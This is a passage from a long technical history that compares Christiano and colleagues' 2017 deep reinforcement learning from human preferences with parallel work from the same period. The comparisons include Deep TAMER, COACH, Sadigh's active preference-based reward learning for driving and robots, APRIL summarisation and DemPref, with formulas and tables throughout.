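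Christiano and colleagues therefore had to solve problems that hardly arise with a linear reward and 30 comparisons. On Atari they trained the reward model on clips of random play before the agent started learning, because with an untrained model the agent might learn a bad policy that it could never unlearn. On the robot tasks they adjusted how strongly the algorithm encouraged random actions, since an agent that settles on one behavior too early may stop exploring while the reward is still changing. They also tested different clip lengths. People need a while to understand even a very short clip, but beyond a certain length the judging time grows in proportion to the length, so the team picked the shortest clips in that range.

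"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also estimated the method's cost. A day of training on a rented machine cost about $25, and 5,000 labels took roughly five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Reducing the number of labels much further would therefore save little money. Earlier researchers had treated comparisons as scarce, but this calculation suggested that they could afford thousands.

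In *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, a talk about the field, Akrour (2024) lists the "main concessions" the 2017 paper made in order to scale. The agent does not plan informative behaviour to show the user, and the program instead picks clips from what the agent has already done. Akrour also questions whether three reward models can capture the program's uncertainty, and whether choosing pairs of clips by how much the models disagree makes the program explore too much. Christiano and colleagues called their own selection rule crude, and wrote that a rule based on the expected value of each answer, as in Akrour's 2012 paper, would be better in principle.

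The idea can therefore fairly be called "trivial", but implementing it was hard. Rahtz needed eight months to get even a simplified version running, although the fact that this version worked suggests that the method needs less engineering than the paper's long appendix implies.

### Whether the older groups were moving to deep networks

The best evidence of what the older groups would have done next dates from before June 2017, because anyone who took up deep networks after that could have got the idea from the paper.

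Some of the components already existed by then. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2012 method by Johannes Fürnkranz and others in which a neural network learned which of two actions is better in a given state. By 2016, researchers had also begun to combine deep networks with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. The two agent algorithms that the 2017 team used dated from 2015 and 2016, so the team applied the idea soon after these tools became available.

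Wirth and colleagues submitted their survey in December 2016, revised it in November 2017 and published it that December. It includes a general recipe for methods that learn a reward: generate runs, ask the expert to compare some of them, fit a reward to the answers, improve the policy, and repeat. The recipe also fits the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues, and it doesn't require the reward to be linear. But Wirth and colleagues describe linear rewards as the most common choice, and they write that they know of no algorithm that can handle comparisons between runs with different starting states. Christiano and colleagues had reported doing that with clips in June 2017, five months before the survey was revised. Either the sentence was out of date or Wirth and colleagues did not think the June paper had solved the problem.

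By 2017, one of the people best placed to take the next step had also changed topic, and another was just finishing a degree. Akrour finished a doctorate on preference-based reinforcement learning in 2014, then spent more than six years at the Technical University of Darmstadt working on robotics and a different problem in reinforcement learning, though he did co-write the survey there. He later returned to the subject, and in the 2024 talk he calls the 2017 paper "one of the first" deep versions of the method. Wirth (2017), *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis from the same university, was submitted on 27 April 2017 and defended on 21 June, nine days after the preference paper came out, according to its title page. A colleague or student could still have had a deep version in progress.

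### Summaries from ten comparisons

A third group in Darmstadt was close to the older tradition and did know about the 2017 result. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018), in *APRIL* (also the name of Akrour's method), trained a program to summarise sets of news articles. They thanked Fürnkranz and Wirth for comments, and cited both the survey and Christiano's Atari work as part of a recent trend. They had therefore read the 2017 paper by August 2018 at the latest, so their work cannot be an independent discovery of the same result.

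Gao and colleagues' system does not match the 2017 result either. The user compares pairs of summaries, and the program fits a linear Bradley–Terry model to 200 features based on pairs of neighbouring words. It then ranks possible summaries and uses each one's position in the ranking as the reward for an older, non-deep reinforcement learning algorithm. The loss function has the same form as the 2017 one and uses the same letter, μ, for the user's answers. Gao and colleagues cite Bradley and Terry for the formula, which was standard, so the similarity may not be a sign of borrowing.

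The summarization program did at least as well with 10 comparisons as an earlier method did with 100. Seven readers preferred its summaries on all three topics they saw, although software, not people, had made the comparisons used to produce them. But 10 comparisons provide very little information. The learned ranking was useful only when the researchers combined it with a ready-made formula for judging summaries, and on its own it did no better than that formula. A deep reward model would have been even less likely to learn a useful ranking from so few comparisons.

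Gao, Meyer and Gurevych wrote that they would "leave neural APRIL for future study". Their *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* presented a version that used neural reinforcement learning to search for the best summary in June 2019, two years after the 2017 paper.

Their 2018 paper also points to better evidence that other researchers were reaching the idea independently. It describes another line of work, in which a program shows a user two outputs and adjusts itself directly after each choice. Julia Kreutzer, Artem Sokolov and Stefan Riezler had applied this approach to neural machine translation in a paper for a conference that opened on 30 July 2017, so they almost certainly began before the June preference paper was public. Their deep network learned from preferences, apparently without any help from OpenAI or DeepMind. But as Gao and colleagues explain, this kind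 of program uses each answer only once and needs hundreds of thousands of them, even from a simulated user who never makes mistakes. It lacks a separate reward model, which made the 2017 method practical because it could go on scoring new behaviour after the person had stopped answering.

### Easy to see, and about to happen

There is a reasonable case that the 2017 idea was ripe. The loop, the clips and the formula had all been published, researchers were adding deep networks to related methods, and two of three expert reviewers thought the extra step was minor. Christiano does not seem to have considered the method profound either. According to *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he described it in 2023 as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder problems.

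But the reviewers were judging the step in hindsight. That they found it easy to understand is little evidence of whether anyone else was about to take it. The older groups had a specific reason not to, since they measured success by how few comparisons a method needed, and a deep reward model does terribly by that standard. Even in 2024 Akrour described the 500 or more answers that deep methods require as unrealistic, and far above what the older methods had needed. The 2017 team was willing to use hundreds or thousands of cheap answers from contractors. This difference in aims may have been the main obstacle, which would explain why nobody in the older line had taken a step that looked so small.

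Christiano's view that someone would certainly have developed the method eventually rests mostly on language models. The argument in another comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, apparently also by Christiano, is that ChatGPT came from a team led by John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who would "pretty obviously" have done this or something equally good. If people had not adopted the method, the commenter adds, the most likely reason would be that cruder alternatives worked just as well. That is plausible, but Schulman is a poor example of an outsider. He worked at OpenAI, had written a 2016 paper on AI safety with Christiano and Amodei, and was the lead author of the algorithm used to train the robots in the 2017 experiments.

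A critic in the same discussion disputed Christiano's related claim that the method mattered little to companies' profits because imitation learning works nearly as well. As quoted in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the critic replied that human feedback was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment. The two systems differed in other ways too, but there is still a tension in Christiano's position. Other companies had less reason to develop the method if it had little commercial value. If it had a lot, they would probably have developed it eventually, but an early start could have made a large difference.

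Without the 2017 paper, comparable work on Atari and MuJoCo seems more likely to have come a few years later than a few months later. None of the three groups with the closest work is known to have been building a deep reward model when the paper appeared. But a much longer delay is hard to believe, because neural translation research had already combined deep networks with preferences.

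## Deep TAMER: learning Atari from ratings instead of comparisons

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) appeared in September 2017, three months after the preference paper, and described an Atari agent that learned from human feedback without using the game score. It reported that nine people had each trained an agent to play *Bowling* in 15 minutes by rating its behaviour as they watched. The researchers were from outside OpenAI and DeepMind. Garrett Warnell, Nicholas Waytowich and Vernon Lawhern worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin. Their work is the strongest candidate from 2017 for parallel invention on Atari, but it is less clear that they invented the same thing.

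### Rating behaviour as it happens

TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", borrows its set-up from animal training. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had a person watch an agent and press one key for good behaviour and another for bad. From these ratings the program learns a function Ĥ(s, a), its prediction of how the person would rate action a in state s. The agent then takes the action with the highest prediction:

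$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \hat{H}(s,a)$$

TAMER learns to predict a trainer's ratings of the agent's actions, without reinforcement learning. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent estimates total future reward because it has to work out which of its many earlier actions led to a reward that arrives late. Knox and Stone argued that an attentive trainer has already done this work, because a person who approves of a move has considered where it leads. The agent can therefore treat each rating as a label on what it has just done. This is equivalent to Q-learning with a discount factor of zero, which ignores later rewards.

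The remaining difficulty is timing, because a fast game advances several steps before a person can press a key. Knox and Stone divided the credit for each rating among the recent steps, according to how likely the person was to be rating each one.

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play the puzzle game *Tetris*, and nineteen trained them on mountain car. The *Tetris* agents cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game. The best programs that learned by themselves eventually cleared hundreds of thousands, but they needed thousands of games and learned nothing in the first hundred. The TAMER agents levelled off early, and most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent could not get any better.

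### What the deep version added

Knox and Stone had used a linear model in both tests. A linear model of raw pixels can hardly represent what matters on a game screen, so Warnell and colleagues used a deep network. But a person supplies only about a thousand ratings in 15 minutes, far too few to train a large network from scratch.

Warnell and colleagues therefore trained most of the network before any person took part. They used an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image and the other tries to reconstruct it, because it needs no labels. They trained it on screens from random play until it could reduce two successive screens, or 51,200 numbers, to 100. They then kept the compressing half fixed and added a small network with two layers of 16 units and one output for each of the game's four actions, so the ratings had to determine only about 2,000 adjustable numbers.

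The program also reused the ratings. It stored every one, along with the steps it might refer to, and trained on this store every 10 steps, while people gave a new rating about every 25. For each stored rating h and step, it reduced the loss

$$\ell = w(t^s,t^e,t^f)\,\big[\hat{H}(s,a)-h\big]^2$$

where w is the probability that a rating given at time t^f refers to the step that lasted from t^s to t^e. Warnell and colleagues assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds was equally likely. At 20 steps a second, each rating therefore applied equally to about 76 steps. This is crude, but it suited *Bowling*, because trainers usually waited two to four seconds to see how many pins fell. When the researchers tried a distribution from the older TAMER work, in which most delays are under a second, the agents did worse.

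### Fifteen minutes of bowling

In *Bowling*, the player moves a bowler up or down, releases the ball and can make it spin once on its way to the pins. Several deep reinforcement learning methods had scored only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270, even after days of training, much more than Deep TAMER received.

Each of the nine trainers first played two games, so that the researchers could compare the agent with its trainer. The trainers then practised giving feedback for ten minutes before training a new agent for 15 minutes. For comparison, the researchers had nine people train agents with the original TAMER on the same screens.

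On average, the Deep TAMER agents outscored their trainers after seven minutes of training, and by 15 minutes they had also outscored a professional game tester. Six of the nine trainers ended up with an agent that played better than they did, and the other three with one about as good. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the pixels, and two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms also learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes. Such algorithms normally need far longer, so this was a weak test of them, but they also fail on this game after 50 to 100 million steps.

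On *Bowling*, the Deep TAMER agents beat DQfD, the method for learning from recorded play that Ibarz's team later built on. This comparison is more telling because DQfD held the previous record on the game and had access to the real score. Warnell and colleagues suggest that the game is hard to play well but easy to judge.

Deep TAMER learned *Bowling* in about 18,000 steps, which also bears on the claim by Christiano and colleagues that learning only while a person gives feedback "appears to be infeasible" on Atari.

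But Warnell and colleagues tested only *Bowling*, a favourable game because it has four actions and the outcome of each throw is visible within seconds. The experiment doesn't show whether 15 minutes of ratings would help an agent make progress in *Seaquest*. Neither preference paper included *Bowling*, so there is no common score to compare. However, the evidence about real people is better here than in the 2017 preference paper, where each result with human labels came from a single run.

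### Separate people, older roots

None of Deep TAMER's four authors worked on the 2017 preference paper or is thanked in it for reading drafts. They used software published by OpenAI, but only to run the game and the two standard algorithms in their comparison.

Warnell and colleagues had read the preference paper by September. They call it "indeed similar to ours" and point out two differences. The preference paper's agent has to keep practising in a simulator while the person answers questions, which may be impossible for a real robot. It also needs around 10 million steps of practice and powerful hardware, while Deep TAMER runs on a laptop. The first difference is slightly overstated, because Deep TAMER's autoencoder also learned from simulated play, though beforehand. Warnell and colleagues do not say when they first heard of the preference paper or whether their own work was already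 under way.

Army sources give only weak evidence of when the project started. Conant (2018), in *Researchers develop new tools to train robots*, reports that the project had an internal Army award and that Warnell was working in Stone's laboratory in Austin. Maupin (2022), in *US Army Combat Capabilities Development Command Army Research Laboratory South Research Summaries*, dates the Army laboratory's Austin-based branch, which places researchers in universities, to April 2017. If Warnell's placement began then, the collaboration was about two months old when the preference paper came out. But Warnell could have arrived earlier, and the project could have started later. Four researchers extending a method that one of them had helped invent could also have done the work in three months.

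The origin of Deep TAMER's ideas is better evidence of independence than the dates. Knox and Stone proposed the method in *TAMER* (2008), nine years before the deep version. The ratings, the greedy choice of actions and the allowance for delay all come from that line of work. Their 2009 paper names a multi-layer neural network as a suitable way to learn the ratings. The store of past experience and the separate output for each action were familiar from DQN. None of Deep TAMER's ideas had to come from the preference paper, and Stone's students and colleagues had an obvious reason to try deep networks once these worked on Atari.

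The original TAMER work influenced Christiano and colleagues, who cite the 2009 paper and remark that TAMER also learns a reward function, though in much simpler settings. Both 2017 papers therefore draw partly on TAMER, which accounts for much of what they have in common. Deep TAMER was probably developed in parallel with Christiano and colleagues' work. A draft dated before June 2017 would confirm this, but none has turned up.

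### Reward model or policy?

In Deep TAMER, Warnell and colleagues train a network to predict a person's ratings, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating. They call the network a "deep reward model" and never train a separate policy. In the 2018 paper on demonstrations and preferences, Ibarz and colleagues describe Deep TAMER as using feedback "to train the policy directly (instead of the reward function)". That is wrong if taken literally, but it is right about the effect, because any change in the predictions immediately changes what the agent does, with no reinforcement learning in between.

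Calling the network a reward model also hides that it learns something closer to a Q-function than to the reward learned in the preference paper. In *Bowling*, moving the bowler into position earns no points. A reward model could correctly assign that move zero reward, because a reinforcement learning agent would discover that it leads to points later. A TAMER agent does not look ahead, so the move itself needs a high predicted rating. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) make this point about the original TAMER in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They say its ratings can be read as examples of an action's long-term value under the best possible play, which is what the Q-function in a deep Q-network estimates.

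| | Deep TAMER | Preference method on Atari, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Rates behaviour as it happens | Picks the better of two clips |
| Number of answers | About 1,000 | 5,500 |
| Human time | 15 minutes, after 10 of practice | About 5 hours |
| Agent's practice | About 18,000 steps | Millions of steps |
| What the network predicts | A person's rating of an action | The reward for a step |
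| How the agent chooses | Highest predicted rating | A policy trained on the predicted reward |
| Games | *Bowling* | Seven others |

If an agent adds up future rewards, a person who praises partial progress can accidentally teach it to repeat that progress forever. MacGlashan and colleagues call these loops "positive reward cycles" and cite earlier research that had found them. The 2018 preference agents had the same problem in *Pong* and *Breakout*, where labellers had rewarded hitting the ball. A TAMER agent doesn't add up future rewards, so it has no incentive to repeat such a loop. But its trainer has to judge every kind of move the agent needs, including those whose benefits come much later.

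By 2013 Knox and Stone had also tried the other approach, using a planning algorithm to maximise the learned reward over a longer period. As MacGlashan and colleagues explain, that required a model of how the environment responds to actions. Pursuing the same goal with a deep network and an agent that needs no such model would have been very close to the preference paper, with ratings in place of comparisons. This seems a short step from Deep TAMER, but the team behind it did not take it. Two of its members went on to write *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern, 2018), which presents a framework for combining several kinds of human input with reinforcement learning. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 system that ran a TAMER agent and a DQN agent in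 parallel and averaged their policies. The DQN agent still learned from the environment's own reward.

Deep TAMER therefore only partly matches the 2017 result. It uses a deep network, human feedback and an Atari game, but it doesn't use comparisons or train an agent by reinforcement learning on a learned reward. Stone, who co-wrote the 2019 survey, seems to have seen the two methods as different in kind, since the survey puts Deep TAMER under "evaluative feedback" and the two preference papers under "human preference".

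### Why the choice of feedback matters

Deep TAMER would nearly match Christiano and colleagues' method if ratings and comparisons were equivalent, but Christiano and colleagues did not think they were. They chose comparisons because they found that people gave them much more consistently than scores, especially on the robot tasks. Their experiment with scores doesn't test this, because a program supplied the exact total reward for each clip. In that experiment, comparisons clearly did better only on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much there. On Atari, the program effectively passed on only whether a reward was positive or negative, which removed that variation.

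MacGlashan and colleagues found that people rated a virtual dog's behaviour by whether it had improved. They asked online workers to train the dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two rounds it walked badly, acceptably or perfectly, depending on the worker's group, and in the third it always took the acceptable route. On a scale from −50 to 50, workers gave the same first step in the third round an average rating of +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been acceptable and −10.8 if it had been perfect.

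This is awkward for any method that treats a rating as a fixed fact about an action. Trainers tend to stop praising an agent once it behaves well, and TAMER may then unlearn the behaviour, which MacGlashan and colleagues say happened in one of their robot tests. Knox and Stone foresaw in 2009 that trainers would raise their standards over time, and called for a learning algorithm that could adjust. Comparisons should suffer less from this, because the trainer judges each clip against the other. Choosing comparisons was therefore a substantive part of the 2017 method, and groups that started from ratings were not necessarily about to make the same choice.

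### Other groups in the same year

MacGlashan and colleagues posted their paper in January 2017, five months before the preference paper. Their answer to shifting ratings was an algorithm called COACH, which treats feedback as a judgement relative to what the agent usually does. In the notation of reinforcement learning, this is the advantage

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

where Q is the expected future reward after taking action a and V is the expected future reward if the agent just follows its current policy π. Praise makes the recent actions more likely and criticism makes them less likely. There is no model of the person's ratings at all, so "training the policy directly" describes COACH much better than Deep TAMER. The researchers used it to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. It was not yet a deep method, and the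 version with deep reinforcement learning, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), came two years later. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can settle on inferior behaviour even when the feedback is of the relative kind it was designed for.

In *Explore, Exploit or Listen*, Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017) at the Georgia Institute of Technology trained a deep Q-network to find an object in a clone of the building game *Minecraft*, with advice about which action to take next. Part of the program chooses whether to follow the advice, use the network's choice or take a random action. It requests advice more often while the network's errors are large, and uses the network's choice more often if the advice keeps differing from it. Accurate advice helped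 the agent learn faster in a harder maze but made no difference in an easy one. All the advice came from a program that knew the best action in every position. The agent also kept its ordinary reward of 100 points for the object and −1 for every step, so it didn't need to learn a reward. Lin and colleagues cite the preference paper, name this as the main difference, and suggest combining the two methods in future.

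By September 2017, at least four groups had connected deep learning to human-style feedback, including the translation researchers who trained a deep network on simulated preferences that summer. The groups had some links: the preference paper cites MacGlashan's, both September papers cite the preference paper, and Stone sat on the board of Cogitai, the company where James MacGlashan worked. But each group was extending a method that it or researchers close to it had developed years earlier. Stone's group extended TAMER, and Lin's extended a 2013 technique for using advice. So somebody would probably have trained deep agents on human feedback in 2017 even without OpenAI and DeepMind. There is much less evidence that somebody would have developed comparison-based deep reward learning, since neither of the other groups working on games was using comparisons or trying to train a reinforcement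 learning agent on a learned reward in place of the game's.

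## Robotics work that learned rewards from comparisons without deep networks

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) described a program that learns how people want a car to drive by showing them pairs of short simulated drives and asking which they prefer. The four researchers worked at the University of California, Berkeley, and none of them had co-written the OpenAI and DeepMind preference paper. They presented their work at a robotics conference in July 2017, a month after that paper came out. It is the strongest candidate for parallel invention of the comparison half of the method, although it used no neural network.

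The robotics researchers chose comparisons for much the same reasons as Christiano and colleagues. They had another reason in the case of driving, since people can demonstrate how they drive themselves but not how they would like a car to drive.

### Learning a few weights

Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis from the same summer, explains the method step by step. The researchers begin by choosing features, which are numbers that describe a drive. They used five: closeness to the edge of the road, position in the lane, speed, heading, and closeness to the other car. The reward for a drive ξ is a weighted sum of its features,

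$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

where Φ(ξ) lists the feature values added up over the drive and w lists the weights. The program has to learn only the weights. Doubling every weight would not change which of two drives is better, so the program considers only weight vectors of length 1 or less. At the start it treats all of them as equally likely.

The person then sees two drives, A and B, that begin in the same situation and in which the other car makes the same moves. Write φ for the difference Φ(A) − Φ(B), and let I be +1 if the person picks A and −1 if they pick B. The program updates its beliefs with

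$$p(I \mid w) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-I\, w\cdot\varphi)}, \qquad p(w \mid I) \propto p(w)\, p(I \mid w)$$

The formula on the left is the Bradley–Terry rule from the preference paper, with a weighted sum in place of Christiano and colleagues' neural network. The formula on the right multiplies the probability of each weight vector by the probability of the person's answer under that vector.

Suppose there are only two features, speed and distance from the other car. Drive A scores 3 on speed and 1 on distance, and drive B scores 1 and 2, so the difference φ is (2, −1). A person with weights (0.8, 0.6) likes speed and would value A at 3 and B at 2. A person with weights (0, 1) cares only about distance and would value A at 1 and B at 2. The program asks someone to compare the drives, and they choose B. The probability of that answer was 27% under the first weights and 73% under the second. If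 the program treated both sets of weights as equally likely beforehand, the distance-only weights are now about 2.7 times as likely as the others.

With two features, the possible weights fill a disc, and each question divides it along a line through the centre. The answer makes the weights on one side less probable but doesn't rule them out, since people make mistakes. After many answers, only a small region still has much probability.

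### Choosing the next question

The program chooses each question to remove as much "volume" as possible, meaning the total probability that an answer takes away before the program rescales what is left. It looks for the difference φ that solves

$$\max_{\varphi}\ \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[1-p(+1\mid w)],\ \mathbb{E}[1-p(-1\mid w)]\,\}$$

where the averages run over the current beliefs about w. Each term is the volume that one of the two answers would remove. Because the program maximises the smaller term, the question should be useful whichever way the person answers. In effect, it looks for a question on which its own beliefs give nearly even odds.

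Two identical drives would also give even odds, but the answer would provide no information. In practice, Sadigh replaced p(I | w) with a simpler function, min(1, exp(I w·φ)), which lowers the probability only of weights that disagree with the answer. With this function, a pair of identical drives removes no volume, so there is no reason to show one. The function gives the same ratio of 2.7 in the two-feature example.

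The program cannot compute the averages exactly, so it estimates them from a sample of weight vectors. It then adjusts the cars' starting positions and movements to make the question remove as much volume as it can manage. This lets it construct situations that drivers seldom meet, such as a choice between two bad outcomes. Sadigh also proved that, ignoring errors from the sampling and the search, the program removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best possible strategy if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For example, asking about three times as many questions would guarantee 95% of the best strategy's result.

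### The driving experiments

In the simulated tests, a program answered the questions using the true weights. Sadigh compared the full method with two simpler versions, one that used random situations and one that picked its questions from a fixed set of examples. Across 200 questions, the full method came closer to the true weights than either version, and its lead over the one with random situations was much clearer than its lead over the other. Picking from a fixed set worked just as well when the questions did not have to correspond to drives that a car could perform.

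By contrast, "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" reported no consistent benefit from choosing clips on which several reward models disagreed. Choosing questions carefully probably matters more when the program has five numbers to learn and can generate the situations itself.

The test with people was much smaller. Each person answered ten questions, and the program started from reference assumptions about sensible driving. People tended to rate drives based on their learned weights above drives based on altered weights. But most of them ended up with very similar weights, so the study did not show that the program could learn individual preferences. Sadigh attributed this similarity to the features and the simulator. The reference assumptions also make it hard to tell how much the ten answers contributed.

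### What the Berkeley group could have known

The Robotics: Science and Systems (RSS) conference normally stops accepting papers in midwinter. IEEE RAS's *RSS 2014* lists a submission deadline of 30 January and a decision date of 30 April, and the conference's *Call for Papers* for 2020 lists a deadline of 31 January. If the 2017 conference kept to a similar calendar, Sadigh and colleagues submitted their paper more than four months before the preference paper was public and learned that theirs had been accepted about six weeks before, so they could hardly have taken the idea from the published version.

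The Berkeley group could in principle have heard of the preference paper privately, since Berkeley is across the bay from OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Sadigh's thesis does not cite that paper, but it does cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and Christiano wrote with others in 2016, so Sadigh knew some of their work. There is no sign that anyone passed on the method, and the group did not need it, because Akrour's *APRIL* had already learned a linear score from comparisons in 2012. Sadigh's thesis cites *APRIL*, and Christiano and colleagues also built on it.

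Most of the resemblance therefore comes from shared earlier work. Sadigh and colleagues claimed novelty for a different feature, the ability to construct questions from continuous movements in a scene with other moving cars. Their paper is still useful evidence, because they preferred comparisons to demonstrations and scores without prompting from OpenAI or DeepMind. Choosing comparisons was not unusual in robotics, although the groups that trained game-playing agents on human feedback in 2017 had used ratings or advice.

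### Ten questions at a time

Sadigh continued the work after moving to Stanford University. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) found that constructing each question took an average of 79 to 189 seconds, depending on the task. Their new version prepared ten questions at once and cut the average to between four and six seconds per question. For 150 questions about tossing a ball, this would reduce the total wait from roughly six hours to ten minutes.

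The ten most informative questions tend to be nearly identical, which makes them a poor batch. Bıyık and Sadigh's best solution starts from 500,000 randomly generated pairs of movements and shortlists the 200 most informative. It then repeatedly finds the two most similar pairs on the shortlist and discards the less informative one, until ten remain. On a simple artificial problem, the program needed more questions this way than when it chose them one by one. But batches did better on two of the simulated tasks, probably because the older one-by-one search often got stuck on poor questions.

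The five simulated tasks were driving, *Lunar Lander*, mountain car, and two that run in MuJoCo, "Swimmer" and "Tosser". Swimmer was also among the robot tasks in the preference paper, so the two lines of work shared a test bed. But Bıyık and Sadigh described each swim by three features (horizontal displacement, vertical displacement and total distance) and measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones in direction, rather than training an agent to swim.

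Ten people also answered 150 questions on driving and on Tosser, a task in which a machine throws a ball towards a green or a red basket. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible steering, and about 100 for reasonable results in Tosser. The preference paper used 700 answers per robot task, seven to ten times as many, but the program here had only four weights to learn in each task.

The ball-tossing answers showed individual tastes that the first driving study had missed. Some people aimed for the green basket but thought landing in the red one was better than missing both. Others preferred a long throw that missed both baskets to one that landed in the red, because the long throw was at least an attempt at the green. In the driving task, one person preferred collisions to leaving the road.

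Bıyık and Sadigh cite the preference paper, so the group knew of it by October 2018. They mention it as an example of choosing questions by how much reward estimates vary, and object that deep reinforcement learning can increase the number of questions required. They also cite earlier work by Wilson and Akrour. At the end of their paper, they list their hand-made features as a limitation and say they plan to learn the reward directly from the robot's movements, still with as few questions as possible. Christiano and colleagues had learned rewards directly from movements sixteen months earlier, but with many more questions.

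Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), from the same circle, also tried to make up for how little each comparison reveals. They proposed asking people about individual features as well.

### Demonstrations as a starting belief

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, addressed the shortage of information differently. Their method, DemPref, starts with one or more demonstrations and then collects comparisons, the same order Ibarz and colleagues had used on Atari. Sadigh was again a co-author.

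The demonstrations give the program a rough idea of the weights before it asks anything. Palan and colleagues assumed that people try to earn a high reward but do so imperfectly, and used

$$p(w \mid \xi^D_1,\dots,\xi^D_n) \propto \exp\Big(\beta^D \sum_{i=1}^{n} w\cdot\Phi(\xi^D_i)\Big)$$

where the ξ^D are the demonstrations and β^D says how far to trust them. Weights under which the demonstrations score well become more probable. Palan and colleagues set β^D to only 0.1. In the two-feature example, a demonstrated drive that scores 1 on speed and 6 on distance would make the distance-only weights 1.17 times as plausible as the speed-loving ones, whereas the single comparison made them 2.7 times as plausible. The comparisons then refine these beliefs by removing volume, as in 2017.

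In simulation, one demonstration and ten questions did as well as 30 questions alone on the driving task, 35 on Lunar Lander, and 20 on "Fetch Reach", a MuJoCo task in which a robot arm reaches for a goal. Three demonstrations were not always better than one. On Fetch Reach, where good demonstrations are hard to produce, three led to slower learning than one, though they still helped compared with none. Ibarz and colleagues found something similar in *Breakout* and *Enduro*, where recordings of a mediocre player held the agents back.

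Palan and colleagues also tried keeping the demonstration as a third option in each question. People ranked all three movements, and the top-ranked one became the third option in the next question. This helped most when the original demonstration was poor. On the driving task, it did better after ten questions than the ordinary version did after 25.

Fifteen people then trained a real Fetch robot, which has an arm with seven joints, in two ways. With DemPref, each person gave one demonstration and answered 15 questions. With a standard program that learns a reward from demonstrations alone, each person gave five demonstrations. People judged the robot better at the task when it was trained with DemPref, and they preferred that system. After training with the standard program, the robot often made no attempt to reach the goal, because the program had put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle.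 People did not find DemPref easier to use, and several complained about the wait for each question, which took about 45 seconds to generate.

The robot in this study learned its movements in a simulator, using PPO and the reward that each person had taught. PPO is the algorithm OpenAI had supplied with RL-Teacher, and Palan and colleagues cite OpenAI's Baselines library for it. The study therefore trained the kind of agent used in deep reinforcement learning on a reward that came largely from human comparisons, which is closer to the 2017 result than any of the group's earlier work. The reward was still a weighted sum of three features.

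### Did two groups think of the combination?

Palan and colleagues knew about the Atari paper when they finished, since they write that Ibarz and colleagues had "explored combining demonstrations and preferences". They say they took a different approach because the Atari method learns one reward for everybody, while they wanted a separate reward for each user. They also considered methods like the Atari one "presently impractical" for physical robots, because collecting data from people who control real machines is slow and expensive. Their own training took about 30 minutes of a person's time.

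Palan and colleagues may have started their project before they read Ibarz and colleagues' paper. That paper appeared less than three months before 1 February 2019, which Robotics: Science and Systems' *Paper Submission Deadline Approaching* gives as the last date for ordinary submissions, and Palan and colleagues' study involved three sets of simulations and fifteen people at a real robot. But they do not describe the two projects as simultaneous, and without an earlier draft there is no good reason to count theirs as an independent discovery.

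DemPref combines Sadigh's questions with a 2007 method for learning rewards from demonstrations, so its components, at least, did not come from Ibarz and colleagues. It also uses demonstrations only to inform the reward, whereas in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari work they mainly taught the agent how to play and reached the reward model only through optional automatic labels. Both groups saw that demonstrations provide a lot of rough information and comparisons a little precise information, and that it makes sense to start with demonstrations.

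Palan and colleagues do not cite the 2017 preference paper, although Sadigh, a co-author, had cited it with Bıyık only months before. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), a later paper on the same combination whose authors include Palan, Landolfi and Sadigh, cites it again. A missing citation is therefore weak evidence that an author had not read a paper. The same caution applies to Sadigh's thesis, so the case for its independence has to rest on the conference dates and the older sources.

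### Whether the missing network is a detail

None of this work matches the 2017 result, because none of it has a neural reward model or a deep agent that learns from pixels.

| | Sadigh and colleagues, 2017 | Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018 | Palan and colleagues, 2019 | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Weighted sum of 5 features | Weighted sum of 3 to 6 features | Weighted sum of 3 or 4 features | Deep network |
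| Answers from people | 10 per person | 150 per person | 15 per person, plus a demonstration | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game |
| Questions | Constructed one at a time | Chosen ten at a time | Constructed one at a time | Clips of the agent's own behaviour |
| What produces the final behaviour | Direct optimisation of the movements | Direct optimisation of the movements | PPO in a simulator | Deep reinforcement learning |

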